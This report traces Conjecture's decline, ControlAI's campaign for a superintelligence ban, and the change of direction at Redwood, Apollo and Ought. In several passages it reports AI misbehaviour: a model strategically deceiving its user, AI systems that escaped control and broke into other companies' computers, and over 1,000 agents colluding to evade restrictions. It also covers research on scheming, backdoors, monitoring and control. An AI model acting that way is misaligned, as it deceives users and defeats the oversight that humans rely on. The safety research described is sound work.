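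The critics saw a more concrete conflict of interest in MATS and ARENA, training programmes whose money and administration Conjecture handled in London. They expected the programmes to do good overall, but thought participants might hesitate to criticise the company that supported them, or become more likely to take a job there without considering other employers. They recommended a more neutral sponsor, or a clear legal separation and a written policy on conflicts of interest. Conjecture could have followed this advice even if the rest of the critique was unfair.

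### The end of the company

The founding team began to break up well before the company closed. Black left the board in December 2023, though Alfour was still working with Leahy on the company's plans a year later.

At the end of 2024 Conjecture had enough cash to pay its debts more than seven times over, so creditors were not forcing it to close. But if its cash had kept falling as fast as in 2024, it would have run out around the end of July 2025. The company lasted longer than that, so it must have cut its spending, earned more or found new money.

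In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending. He had already been advising ControlAI, and now became its US Director.

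## How did its founders come to campaign for a ban on superintelligence?

Conjecture's founders began campaigning in 2023, while the company still had money and a new research programme. They first tried to persuade other AI researchers, then governments, and by that autumn were calling for a halt to all progress towards AGI. Their colleague Andrea Miotti set up the campaign group ControlAI to make the case to politicians and the public. By August 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed its campaign. In September two members of the US Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, though there is little evidence that ControlAI's work led to the proposal.

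### From researchers to governments

In Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the founders admitted that they were at first "dismissive that coordination was tractable". They changed their minds because other alignment laboratories were keener to cooperate than they had expected, and researchers seemed to argue in good faith and change their views when they heard better arguments. They had also met many machine-learning experts who had never heard a strong technical case for working on alignment.

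Coordination at this stage meant talking to researchers. The founders hoped for long conversations with sceptics and public debates about the main disagreements in the field. They did not propose a pause or mention lobbying governments.

They went much further in the spring of 2023. In March Leahy signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, which was easier for them because it did not call for a pause. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by June Leahy was doing a lot of outreach to British policymakers and had given at least 16 podcast and press interviews.

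Miotti, who worked on policy at Conjecture, argued in TIME that year that preventing extinction would take strong international coordination. Conjecture also proposed MAGIC, a plan to move development of the most advanced AI into a single international body. The plan went much further than a six-month pause because it would have ended the race between companies. It would also have given cognitive emulation time to catch up.

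The founders probably started campaigning because they expected dangerous AI within a few years and no longer believed that any research programme, including their own, would be ready in time. Lack of money does not explain the change. The company's accounts imply that it still had about £7.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, when Leahy was already one of the best-known advocates of a halt.

### The quarrel over honesty

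In October 2023 Leahy and Alfour (signing as "Gabe") attacked the AI safety community, whose good faith Conjecture had praised eleven months earlier. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* criticised people in the field who privately thought that AGI progress should stop but publicly argued for something milder. They reasoned that a halt was politically impossible, and that asking for one would damage their credibility on the policies they could get. They therefore chose their words carefully and avoided outright falsehoods.

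The two founders called this lying, arguing that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They also thought it was a terrible strategy, because the silence helped make a halt impossible. Suppose 100 experts want a halt, but 95 keep quiet because the idea sounds extreme. A minister who consults them all will hear it from only five and dismiss it as a fringe view. The other 95 will then feel they were right to keep quiet.

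Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to pause if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards. The Alignment Research Center had called such policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The founders complained that, as a result, people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to keep building larger models. They wanted the Center and Open Philanthropy to announce that progress should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance everyone would die.

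The post singled out Paul Christiano, who had founded the Center, for his silence. In a reply that was evidently his, he denied that he had hidden anything. He often said that the world would be safer if it built AI later and more slowly, but he thought this would be costly and politically difficult and would probably require clearer evidence of danger.

A reader on friendly terms with the groups under attack made the more damaging objection that these groups did not secretly agree with the founders. This reader guessed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 35 percent overall, 25 percent if the United States ordered a pause in scaling in 2024, 5 percent if a good regulator enforced something like responsible scaling policies, and 3 percent if there was a worldwide halt of ten years or more, starting with chip production. The numbers were rough, and they partly reflected how much else would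 have to be going well in a world that managed such a halt, but someone who believed them could campaign for regulation in good faith.

Another reader, who had interviewed people in AI policy while assessing grants, described something closer to what the founders had complained about. Many of the people interviewed worried more about AI taking over, but spoke to officials about AI-designed bioweapons because that risk was easier to get taken seriously. The reader considered this normal politics, and would have called it lying only if someone had given a misleading answer to a direct question. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, the founders' side rejected the excuse that lies of omission are not lies.

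The founders had identified a real habit, but they had no good evidence that the people they named had it. Their post also treated a preference for regulation as cover for a hidden wish to stop, though it often wasn't. The post made enemies among the researchers Conjecture had hoped to coordinate with a year earlier.

### Who founded ControlAI, and who pays for it?

Leahy and Alfour wrote the post for other researchers, while ControlAI took the same demand to the public. ControlAI was campaigning by October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Leahy had spoken about extinction risk at the House of Lords in September, and the organisers invited him to speak at the summit. He worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause, criticised the large AI companies for trying to avoid regulation, and worried that the summit would do nothing about AI that surpassed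 humans.

Sources disagree about whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI. ControlAI's *About Us* names Miotti as founder and chief executive. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists Leahy as a co-founder from November 2023, but it relies on a single source, which a language model checked, and the date is too late. The ControlAI Podcast's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy* introduced Miotti as ControlAI's director and Leahy as Conjecture's chief executive. *Connor Leahy*, on ControlAI's website, credits him with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture, but not ControlAI. Miotti therefore has the better claim to be the founder. Leahy advised ControlAI before joining its staff, and he may well have helped start it.

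ControlAI was linked to Conjecture mainly through people. Miotti had worked at Conjecture, Adam Shimi became a policy researcher at ControlAI, and Alfour co-wrote ControlAI's long-term plan. ControlAI is legally separate, however, and has no shareholders. In Britain it is a company limited by guarantee, whose members promise to contribute a small sum if it closes. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity. Its US donors usually get no tax deduction, and it does not normally have to publish their names.

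ControlAI is funded by donations, but most of its donors are unknown. It registered as a lobbyist in Germany in January 2026, using its Washington address, and had to disclose some of its finances. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026), it received between €110,001 and €120,000 from February to December 2025. Almost all of this came from one donor, Secure Future Research, which attached no conditions. That might pay for one or two employees, so it cannot have covered the whole campaign. The entry probably concerns only the American organisation, and ControlAI does not name the British organisation's donors on its *About Us* page.

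### The Compendium and A Narrow Path

ControlAI and its allies published the reasoning behind their campaign in October 2024 in *The Compendium*, a long introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell, who wrote it, had all worked at Conjecture. They repeated Conjecture's complaint that developers do not understand the systems they train, and argued that an AI able to do all human intellectual work could also do AI research, and might improve itself until nobody could control it. They considered existing alignment research far too weak to prevent this. They believed the companies racing to build such an AI would not stop voluntarily, so they wanted citizens to press their governments to step in.

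Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan in three phases. In the first, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI that can break out of the computers it runs on and AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and they would require licenses to develop powerful models. In the second, international institutions would keep the system from collapsing if countries fell out or someone tried to cheat. In the third, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

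The first phase of *A Narrow Path* contains a version of Conjecture's technical idea, boundability. All developers would have to show in advance that a system lacked certain dangerous abilities. This would turn boundability from a design goal into a legal requirement, though the plan leaves most of the science for later.

Conjecture had not given up its own design. It published its roadmap for cognitive software two months later, but political action now came first. When readers later asked what ControlAI would do after winning, Miotti replied that it might close. He did not know whether anyone should then try to build a safe superintelligence, but said that an enforced ban would have to come first.

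### A sales method for lawmakers

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, published by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in April 2026, explains how they expected to get an international ban. Treaties are usually the work of officials in the executive branch, who rarely take bold positions on their own. These officials respond to colleagues, family, news, parliaments and voters. ControlAI therefore wants all these people to hear that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

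ControlAI wants them to worry specifically about extinction rather than about AI in general. A ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and Miotti and colleagues think governments will settle for half-measures unless they believe survival is at stake. For this reason, ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres. Leahy had earlier been less strict, arguing that governments should start by regulating deepfakes.

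Miotti and colleagues base the approach on the same diagnosis as the October 2023 post. They blame the lack of progress on experts who have not been open about their fears, and report that most lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the danger plainly. They say one honest conversation is often enough to win support.

ControlAI organises its conversations with lawmakers like a sales funnel, counting how many move from each stage to the next. Staff ask lawmakers for a meeting, brief them, and then ask them to support a public statement. After that, they try to get the lawmaker to mention extinction or the need to prevent superintelligence in a speech or article. In April 2026 ControlAI had 110 supporters in Britain and counted 21 such public declarations there, roughly one for every five signatures. Because the group measures each stage, it can give a recent graduate the job of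 raising the number. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress and six to work on state legislatures. It would also match its British effort in the other G7 countries and buy around two billion views of its advertisements. The staffing figures are realistic, since each of the 18 would need to meet only about 30 of Congress's 535 voting members in three to six months. There is much less support for the forecast by Miotti and colleagues, who put the chance of achieving a ban at about 10 percent with this budget and about 30 percent with $500 million. In the discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader pointed out that the only support for these odds was a footnote attributing them mostly to "gut feeling".

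The plan also assumes that the campaign will meet little organised resistance, because almost nobody wants to die. Yet Miotti himself reported that Washington lobbyists had received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that a political fund opposed to AI regulation had raised more than $125 million. He said his estimate already allowed for heavier lobbying by AI companies. But even if almost nobody wants to die, those companies only have to persuade politicians that the risk is small, or that a ban would do more harm.

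### What has the campaign achieved?

ControlAI's figures show that it can reach politicians. They are weaker evidence that it has changed what governments do.

| Country | ControlAI's own figures | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 125 lawmakers supporting the campaign by August 2026 | A Guardian report on the signatories; two debates in the House of Lords |
| Canada | 89 lawmakers briefed by April 2026, and over 30 supporters by August | Parliamentary records of expert testimony |
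| United States | 18 members of Congress and over 90 congressional offices briefed by April 2026 | ControlAI's place on a list of supporters of the Kill Switch Act |

The British result is the most impressive. The Guardian reported on 8 December 2025 that scores of parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* lists supporters including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale, MPs from opposing parties. Parliament has 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so fewer than a tenth of its members have signed. The call, as the Guardian describes it, is for regulation, which commits its supporters to much less than a ban would.

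In January 2026 the House of Lords held one debate on the risks of AI systems and another on superintelligence. ControlAI claims to have prompted two debates there. This is plausible, because it had spent more than a year briefing peers, but the subject was also in the news and peers had their own reasons to discuss it. The British government has not adopted a ban.

Leahy and Alfour testified together before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025, when both were still working on Conjecture. Leahy became ControlAI's US Director in March 2026 and has run its American work from Washington since then. ControlAI had been briefing Congress since mid-2025, though judging by its figures, most of these meetings were with staff rather than members. It says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives.

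*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, lists ControlAI among five supporters of the Kill Switch Act, a bill to let the government intervene quickly when an AI system gets out of control. This is some outside confirmation that the group now takes part in American lawmaking. It shows that a congressional office valued, or at least accepted, ControlAI's support, but not that ControlAI helped write the bill.

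### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill much closer to ControlAI's aims. They unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill has not become law.

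The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor powerful systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies that broke the law could lose their right to exist. The United States would also have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence being built elsewhere.

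Miotti welcomed the bill as the first American one of its kind. ControlAI may have had some influence, since the bill matches what the group had been asking for and it had been briefing Congress for more than a year. But the sponsors' announcement does not mention ControlAI. It refers to AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped human control and broken into other companies' computers, and to more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had worked together to evade their restrictions. Sanders had also been warning about losing control of superintelligence since at least November 2025. These events and his existing views are enough to explain why he proposed a ban when he did.

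The politics have also been less favourable than ControlAI expected. Miotti and colleagues predicted that extinction risk would be a nonpartisan issue, but both sponsors are leading progressives, and Sanders presents the ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Donald Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that America was well ahead of China.

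### Could a ban be enforced?

Trump's remark points to the most common objection, that a ban would hand the lead to whoever ignored it. *Against an AI Research Moratorium* used game theory to make this argument. Each government or company can join a moratorium, openly refuse, or claim to join while continuing in secret. Those who cheat gain power over those who comply, so the moratorium would lead to a hidden arms race among the most secretive and paranoid. The argument was about a six-month pause, but a permanent ban would give cheats even more time.

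ControlAI replies that countries have a shared interest in a ban, because nobody wins a race that ends in extinction. That argument works only for leaders who believe the race would end that way. A president who puts the risk at 1 percent and expects a rival to gain lasting military superiority may prefer to race.

A better answer is to make cheating hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, designed a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they would find it harder to detect a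 small team secretly developing better training methods, which would let a cheat use fewer chips.

Other opponents fear that a world authority strong enough to stop all dangerous AI research might become a permanent tyranny. *A Narrow Path* would rely on new international institutions, so it has to answer this objection too. Casar makes a more modest case for America acting first. He told reporters that no other industry is allowed to set its own safety rules according to how much risk it is willing to accept. That is a good reason for domestic regulation, but it does not address a foreign rival that continues its research.

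### Does the message put people off?

Some researchers who share the founders' fears dislike the way they campaign. One critic complained that a group affiliated with Conjecture had run advertisements against safety measures it considered too weak. The critic thought such tactics endangered cooperation between laboratories, researchers and governments that was already making AI somewhat safer, and that a small group should be especially careful when most informed people think its actions could backfire.

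More recently, a commenter accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of blurring the difference between extinction and other risks. Miotti replied with a list of speeches, articles and testimony about extinction going back to 2023, and asked for examples of the alleged deception. His list shows that ControlAI did not hide its main concern, but not whether every campaign was equally clear about it. Leahy's interest in deepfakes might have confused some people.

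ControlAI cites the number of lawmakers who have signed up as evidence that blunt warnings work, but these are people who agreed to a meeting and liked what they heard. The funnel does not count any politicians who decided that the group was too extreme and became less willing to listen to anyone else. At least one ally, the Alliance for Secure AI, kept its distance from the American bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

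Miotti also accepts that a coalition strong enough to ban superintelligence might include people who want to ban many other technologies. He would consider that bad, though better than extinction, and says it is one reason ControlAI talks only about superintelligence.

### Would the Act ban existing AI?

The bill's wording causes a different problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than outperforming people at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. A court could easily find that such a system already met the definition.

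The bill would also ban AI with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or change its own workings. Existing models can deceive people, and in November 2026 Reason magazine argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from it. The agency could also supervise the removal of a dangerous ability instead of destroying the whole system. These assurances would help a company only if the final text supported them, because the penalties would depend on the definition, not the sponsors' intentions.

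The objection is less serious for ControlAI's own proposal, which defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation and so clearly excludes current products. But that definition would be hard to enforce in time, since nobody can safely build a system to find out whether it is more powerful than a country. Lawmakers need an earlier warning sign that is absent from ordinary software. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. *A Narrow Path* had proposed a similar ban two years before.

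## How did groups funded by Open Philanthropy change course?

Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit funded mainly by grants from Open Philanthropy, began to move away from interpretability in December 2022, a month after Conjecture's founders published their own doubts about it. Apollo Research started in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and has since moved away from interpretability too. Ought, an older nonprofit, kept its aims but moved most of its staff into a company with private investors.

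### Redwood Research

Redwood took up AI safety research in mid-2021. In its first project, it tried to build a filter to stop a language model from ever describing an injury when continuing fan fiction. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt later gave a frank account of this project and what followed. Shlegeris had been one of Redwood's leaders from the start, and Greenblatt joined as a researcher soon afterwards.

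Shlegeris thought the project had gone surprisingly badly. The filter was only somewhat harder to fool than ones built with simpler methods, but Redwood at first made it sound like a bigger success. He blamed this on competition with Anthropic for staff, which had made him want Redwood to look strong. Grants do not remove that pressure. Redwood corrected its claims after complaints, the most helpful of which came from "Holden", evidently Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and a member of Redwood's board. Few donors sit on the boards of groups they fund, so Redwood was unusually close to its main funder.

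In late 2021, when the filter still seemed to be going well, Redwood put part of its team on interpretability. Anthropic had shared some unpublished work on it, and Paul Christiano, who advised Redwood, thought it was a reasonable direction. Shlegeris also expected the work to suit his talent for inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks that was a poor reason, because the field needed people to run many simple experiments.

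Redwood's researchers soon wanted to know how good their explanations were. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured this in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, with the activation-swapping test that Conjecture's critics later praised. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a bag to" and correctly continues with "Anna". A researcher believes that one part of the network records only whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. To test this, she replaces that part's activations with those from a sentence about Carl and Dora in which the second name is also repeated. If she is right, the model should still answer "Anna". If it does worse, that part was carrying information her explanation left out.

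Repeating such swaps over many sentences gives the explanation a score. Suppose the model's average error is normally 1, rises to 3 when the activations come from random sentences, and is 2 after the swaps the explanation allows. The explanation then accounts for (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or half, of the model's performance.

Redwood scored various explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the results were unimpressive. Shlegeris said this shook the team, which had believed some of these explanations were good. Both men also felt the published literature made the field's understanding sound deeper than it was.

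Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to find out how very small language models, with two to four layers, choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behaviour because it mattered a lot to the models' predictions, whereas he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviour that looked easy to explain. He found a tangle of small rules that adjusted one another. For instance, a model might give a word more attention if it was capitalised, then partly cancel the effect elsewhere. He could reproduce the statistics only by training another model. Redwood never published most of this work, so outsiders cannot check it, and Greenblatt warned that the results might not fully carry over to larger models.

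Shlegeris recalled that the turning point came around December 2022, when Redwood was running a training course in interpretability. He spent a week's break alone in the classroom, wondering whether the subject deserved so much effort. He and Greenblatt also went through the problems that might require looking inside a model. For most of them, they could think of an easier first step that did not involve explaining the model in terms a person could understand.

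In the first half of 2023, before Redwood left interpretability, its researchers looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give them an advantage over testing it from outside. In a project on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, they found that simple methods worked better than their sophisticated ones.

Redwood's next direction came out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. She asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt what they would do if they had to align powerful AI right away, and Greenblatt spent the following months working on an answer. By late 2023 Redwood was concentrating on ways to limit the harm a model could do even if nobody could trust it. The funder's employee contributed to the change only by asking a question, which Shlegeris had already been giving talks on for years.

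Redwood's funding makes it unlikely that a renewal deadline forced the change. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021, when Redwood was new. In August 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, which would have lasted until about February 2024. Shlegeris's doubts came four months into that period. All this money was for general support, so Redwood did not have to spend it on interpretability.

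Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.3 million for Redwood in 2023, again for general support. At the previous grant's rate of about $594,000 a month, this would have lasted nine months. Open Philanthropy may have recommended less because it had become more cautious, or only because Redwood needed less. Redwood's research team had shrunk from a peak of 15 to about ten. Redwood also ran a large shared office, so not all of these grants paid for research.

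The collapse of FTX makes it harder to tell why Redwood changed course. FTX's Future Fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived, and the collapse came only weeks before Shlegeris's doubts. He and Greenblatt attributed the change to disappointment with the research, and their account is detailed enough to be convincing. But they were looking back after several years and may have forgotten how much they worried about money at the time.

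Greenblatt wondered whether Redwood had since overcorrected by choosing manageable projects over ambitious ones. Conjecture's founders had responded to similar disappointment with an even more ambitious programme.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research opened at the end of May 2023, three months after Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation. It studied how to tell whether an AI model was deceiving people by testing the model's behaviour and examining its internals. Its interpretability researchers began with superposition, the problem Conjecture's team had worked on. They planned to scale up their experiments quickly and then either commit to the approach or drop it.

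Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 and names interpretability as one of the new group's two main interests. A second grant, of $2,178,700, followed in May 2024, according to *Apollo Research — General Support* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. By then Open Philanthropy was describing Apollo as an organisation that developed evaluations, meaning tests of what AI models can and will do, and listed interpretability further down.

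The tests had brought Apollo most of its public attention. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, its researchers showed that a language model could strategically deceive its own user under pressure. Apollo Research (2024) reported that the BBC and Bloomberg had mentioned the work. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024), it also tested OpenAI's o1 before the public release. The update still listed interpretability as part of Apollo's technical research, but the evaluations team planned to do more in 2025.

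By May 2026 Apollo no longer included interpretability when it described its work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers research on scheming (an AI's hidden pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), the monitoring of AI agents, and governance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* still lists an earlier interpretability paper, on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts. The change therefore happened between December 2024 and May 2026. Apollo does not seem to have explained it publicly. It may have dropped unsuccessful work, as planned, or found that AI companies and governments had more use for its tests.

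Apollo did explain why it later made evaluations the second priority in its work on scheming. They could not show what the next generation of models would do. Apollo now mainly studies how training on longer tasks changes a model's behaviour, and whether developers can still correct a model that has learned to notice when they are watching.

Apollo started on grants but has also built a product, Watcher, which lets a company's security staff set limits on coding agents, block unwanted actions as they happen and review past runs. Its monitoring team has a research group and a product group. The research group's work is meant to supply monitors for the product, and customers' experience is meant to show where those monitors fail. Conjecture, by contrast, had tried to keep its product team and its researchers apart.

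### Ought and Elicit

Ought went much further in that direction. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded it as a nonprofit, and it was still new when Open Philanthropy first supported it in May 2018. It aimed to use machine learning to help people think. Its early research focused on factored cognition, breaking a hard question into parts small enough for different people or programs to answer separately.

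Suppose someone wants to know whether a medical trial shows that a drug works. One helper checks how the doctors chose the patients, another checks how many dropped out, and a third checks the size of the effect. A fourth sees only their short answers and combines them. If the conclusion looks wrong, a reader can trace the problem to a particular step, much as in Conjecture's later plan for cognitive emulation.

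Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in 2018. This grant and a separate one from Christiano, then Open Philanthropy's technical adviser, were meant to let Ought hire up to three people and operate for one to three years. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $1 million over two years. *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a further $1,593,333 two months later, bringing Open Philanthropy's three grants to about $3.1 million.

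Ought then built Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to find research papers and to extract and organise the important information in them. While Elicit was still part of the nonprofit, Ought's staff discussed how to pay for it. They were trying out user donations and thought they might later launch more commercial products, such as a service that let research organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

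In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate public benefit corporation. Such a corporation is for-profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made enough profit.

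The board gave two reasons. It thought the best way to pursue Ought's mission was for Elicit to raise money and grow as a company, and it believed the stake made the sale financially sensible for Ought. The three directors, including Christiano, had no conflicting interest in the new company and took advice from lawyers and an independent valuer.

Elicit had raised $9 million from investors, nearly three times the total of those three grants, and reported more than 200,000 users a month. Ought had already built Elicit as a nonprofit, so investors did not cause its turn towards products. Their money made it possible to expand a product that already had users, whereas Conjecture took investment first and then had to look for a product to sell.

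### What were the terms of the grants?

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood and Ought general support, which they could spend on whatever work they thought best within their missions. Grants with a published term usually ran for one to three years. Renewal was never guaranteed, but all three groups received more than one round of grants, and Redwood received a grant in the year it changed direction.

Open Philanthropy attached tighter conditions to the grants it offered through a public call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022. The grants were for up to $1 million over at most two years. Applicants had to set out the steps of the project, what they hoped to learn and how this would make advanced AI less dangerous. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. The grants were not renewable, though Open Philanthropy might invite researchers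 who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. A group funded only by such a grant would have found it harder than Redwood did to drop its project halfway.

Interpretability was one of the request's four subjects, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful. Olah, who wrote the interpretability part, wanted researchers to translate trained networks into algorithms that people could read, so that auditors could catch dangers nobody had thought to test for. The field was far from this goal. By his estimate, researchers understood about 30 percent of the neurons in InceptionV1, and the largest circuit they had traced had around 50,000 weights.

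Olah particularly wanted methods that would work on much larger models, and he named polysemantic neurons as another major obstacle. Conjecture took up both problems a few months later, so its first research programme was close to what the largest philanthropic funder was asking for. Olah would also have considered a model designed to be understandable, provided it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train. Cognitive emulation would probably not have met that condition, because Conjecture expected it to be slower to develop.

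Open Philanthropy remained interested in interpretability after Redwood lost interest. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Seven of the areas were about making models more transparent, including finding the features that models use, testing interpretability methods against benchmarks, and designing more transparent networks. Projects would typically last 6 to 24 months, and groups could also ask for money to start a new organisation.

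The list also included tests of the kind of safeguards Redwood had been working on since 2023, so the research group seems to have moved first and the funder followed. Good Ventures lists a further $1.1 million for Redwood to work with outside researchers on projects related to the 2025 request.

### Did Open Philanthropy turn Conjecture down?

No public record shows whether Conjecture asked Open Philanthropy to pay for its own research, or how Open Philanthropy responded if it did. Conjecture spent so long approaching donors in 2022 that it probably raised the subject with Open Philanthropy, the largest of them. But Open Philanthropy publishes the grants it recommends and not the requests it declines. It declines most requests, often because the work suits another funder better, so even a known refusal would not prove that it thought the research was poor.

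The 2021 request was open to people working in industry, but it closed two months before Conjecture registered as a company. Its $1 million limit was also at most a tenth of the eight-digit sum Leahy wanted at once.

Redwood's grants cast some doubt on Leahy's claim that few donors would give so much to an unproven team. Redwood received nearly that much in its first year, when it had hardly any results, and more in its second. But it had advantages that Conjecture lacked. Christiano and Cotra had endorsed it, and one of the leaders of its funder was on its board. Leahy may have been right that a team without such connections could not expect similar funding.

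Open Philanthropy was willing to work with Conjecture after the company changed direction. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* dates one of the grants for hosting a training programme to April 2023, two months after the company proposed cognitive emulation. The grant did not cover the new research, so it is little evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of that work.

### Advocacy and calls for a pause

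In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour wanted Open Philanthropy to announce that progress towards AGI should stop. There is no record of such an announcement, or of a formal statement against a pause. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its grants for AI governance and policy, gave one reason in a forum post under the name lukeprog. He explained that he was writing only for himself because Open Philanthropy had no single view on how likely superintelligence was to kill everyone.

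Muehlhauser's view was fairly close to the founders'. He had thought since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power. He was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He wanted those who were more certain to make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

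But he did not expect public argument to achieve much by itself while the evidence was so unclear and AI had caused so few deaths. He thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years out of public view. His examples included export controls on chips, government AI safety institutes and the responsible scaling policies that Leahy and Alfour had attacked.

Open Philanthropy's AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies. They funded a wide range of groups to develop and debate policies, and some of these groups campaigned for opposite things. Most of its AI governance funding went to training people and basic research. ControlAI works very differently, promoting a single message.

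The donors' preferences also limited what Open Philanthropy could support. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team had recommended such work to other donors, and that good proposals were harder to find than money. A reader doubted this, estimating that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that the figure was wrong, especially for his team. Even if he was right, a group that Good Ventures did not want to fund had to depend on fewer, less predictable donors.

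### The four groups side by side

The sums for the three grant-funded groups cover only the Open Philanthropy grants for their own work up to 2024.

| Group | Start and first agenda | Main funding | When it changed | New direction | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | March 2022; interpretability, simulators and the study of alignment research | Private investors, probably low tens of millions of dollars | February 2023 | Cognitive emulation, later joined by campaigning | Earlier research was too slow to matter before advanced AI arrived |
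| Redwood Research | Mid-2021; a filter for harmful text, then interpretability | $25.4 million in grants, 2021–2023 | December 2022 to late 2023 | Limiting the harm an untrusted model could do | Explanations scored poorly, and easier methods often existed |
| Apollo Research | May 2023; interpretability and tests for deception | $3.7 million in grants, 2023–2024 | Between December 2024 and May 2026 | Scheming, monitoring of agents, and governance | None known for leaving interpretability |
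| Ought | New in May 2018; factored cognition | $3.1 million in grants, 2018–2020 | September 2023 | Most staff moved to Elicit, a company with $9 million from investors | A company could raise money and grow |

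## Did investors' money shape when and where Conjecture turned?

Investors' money probably did not make Conjecture drop interpretability or take up cognitive emulation, but a shortage of money did push the company to settle on a single research programme. The clearest evidence that funders affected the work concerns philanthropists, whose support the founders sought for much of 2022. Investors had no evident reason to want Conjecture to campaign, but they had little power to prevent it.

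Five explanations fit at least part of this history, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Investors wanted revenue | Research chosen for what would sell, and changes of direction under pressure from shareholders | Unsupported for cognitive emulation; possible for a change of product in 2025 |
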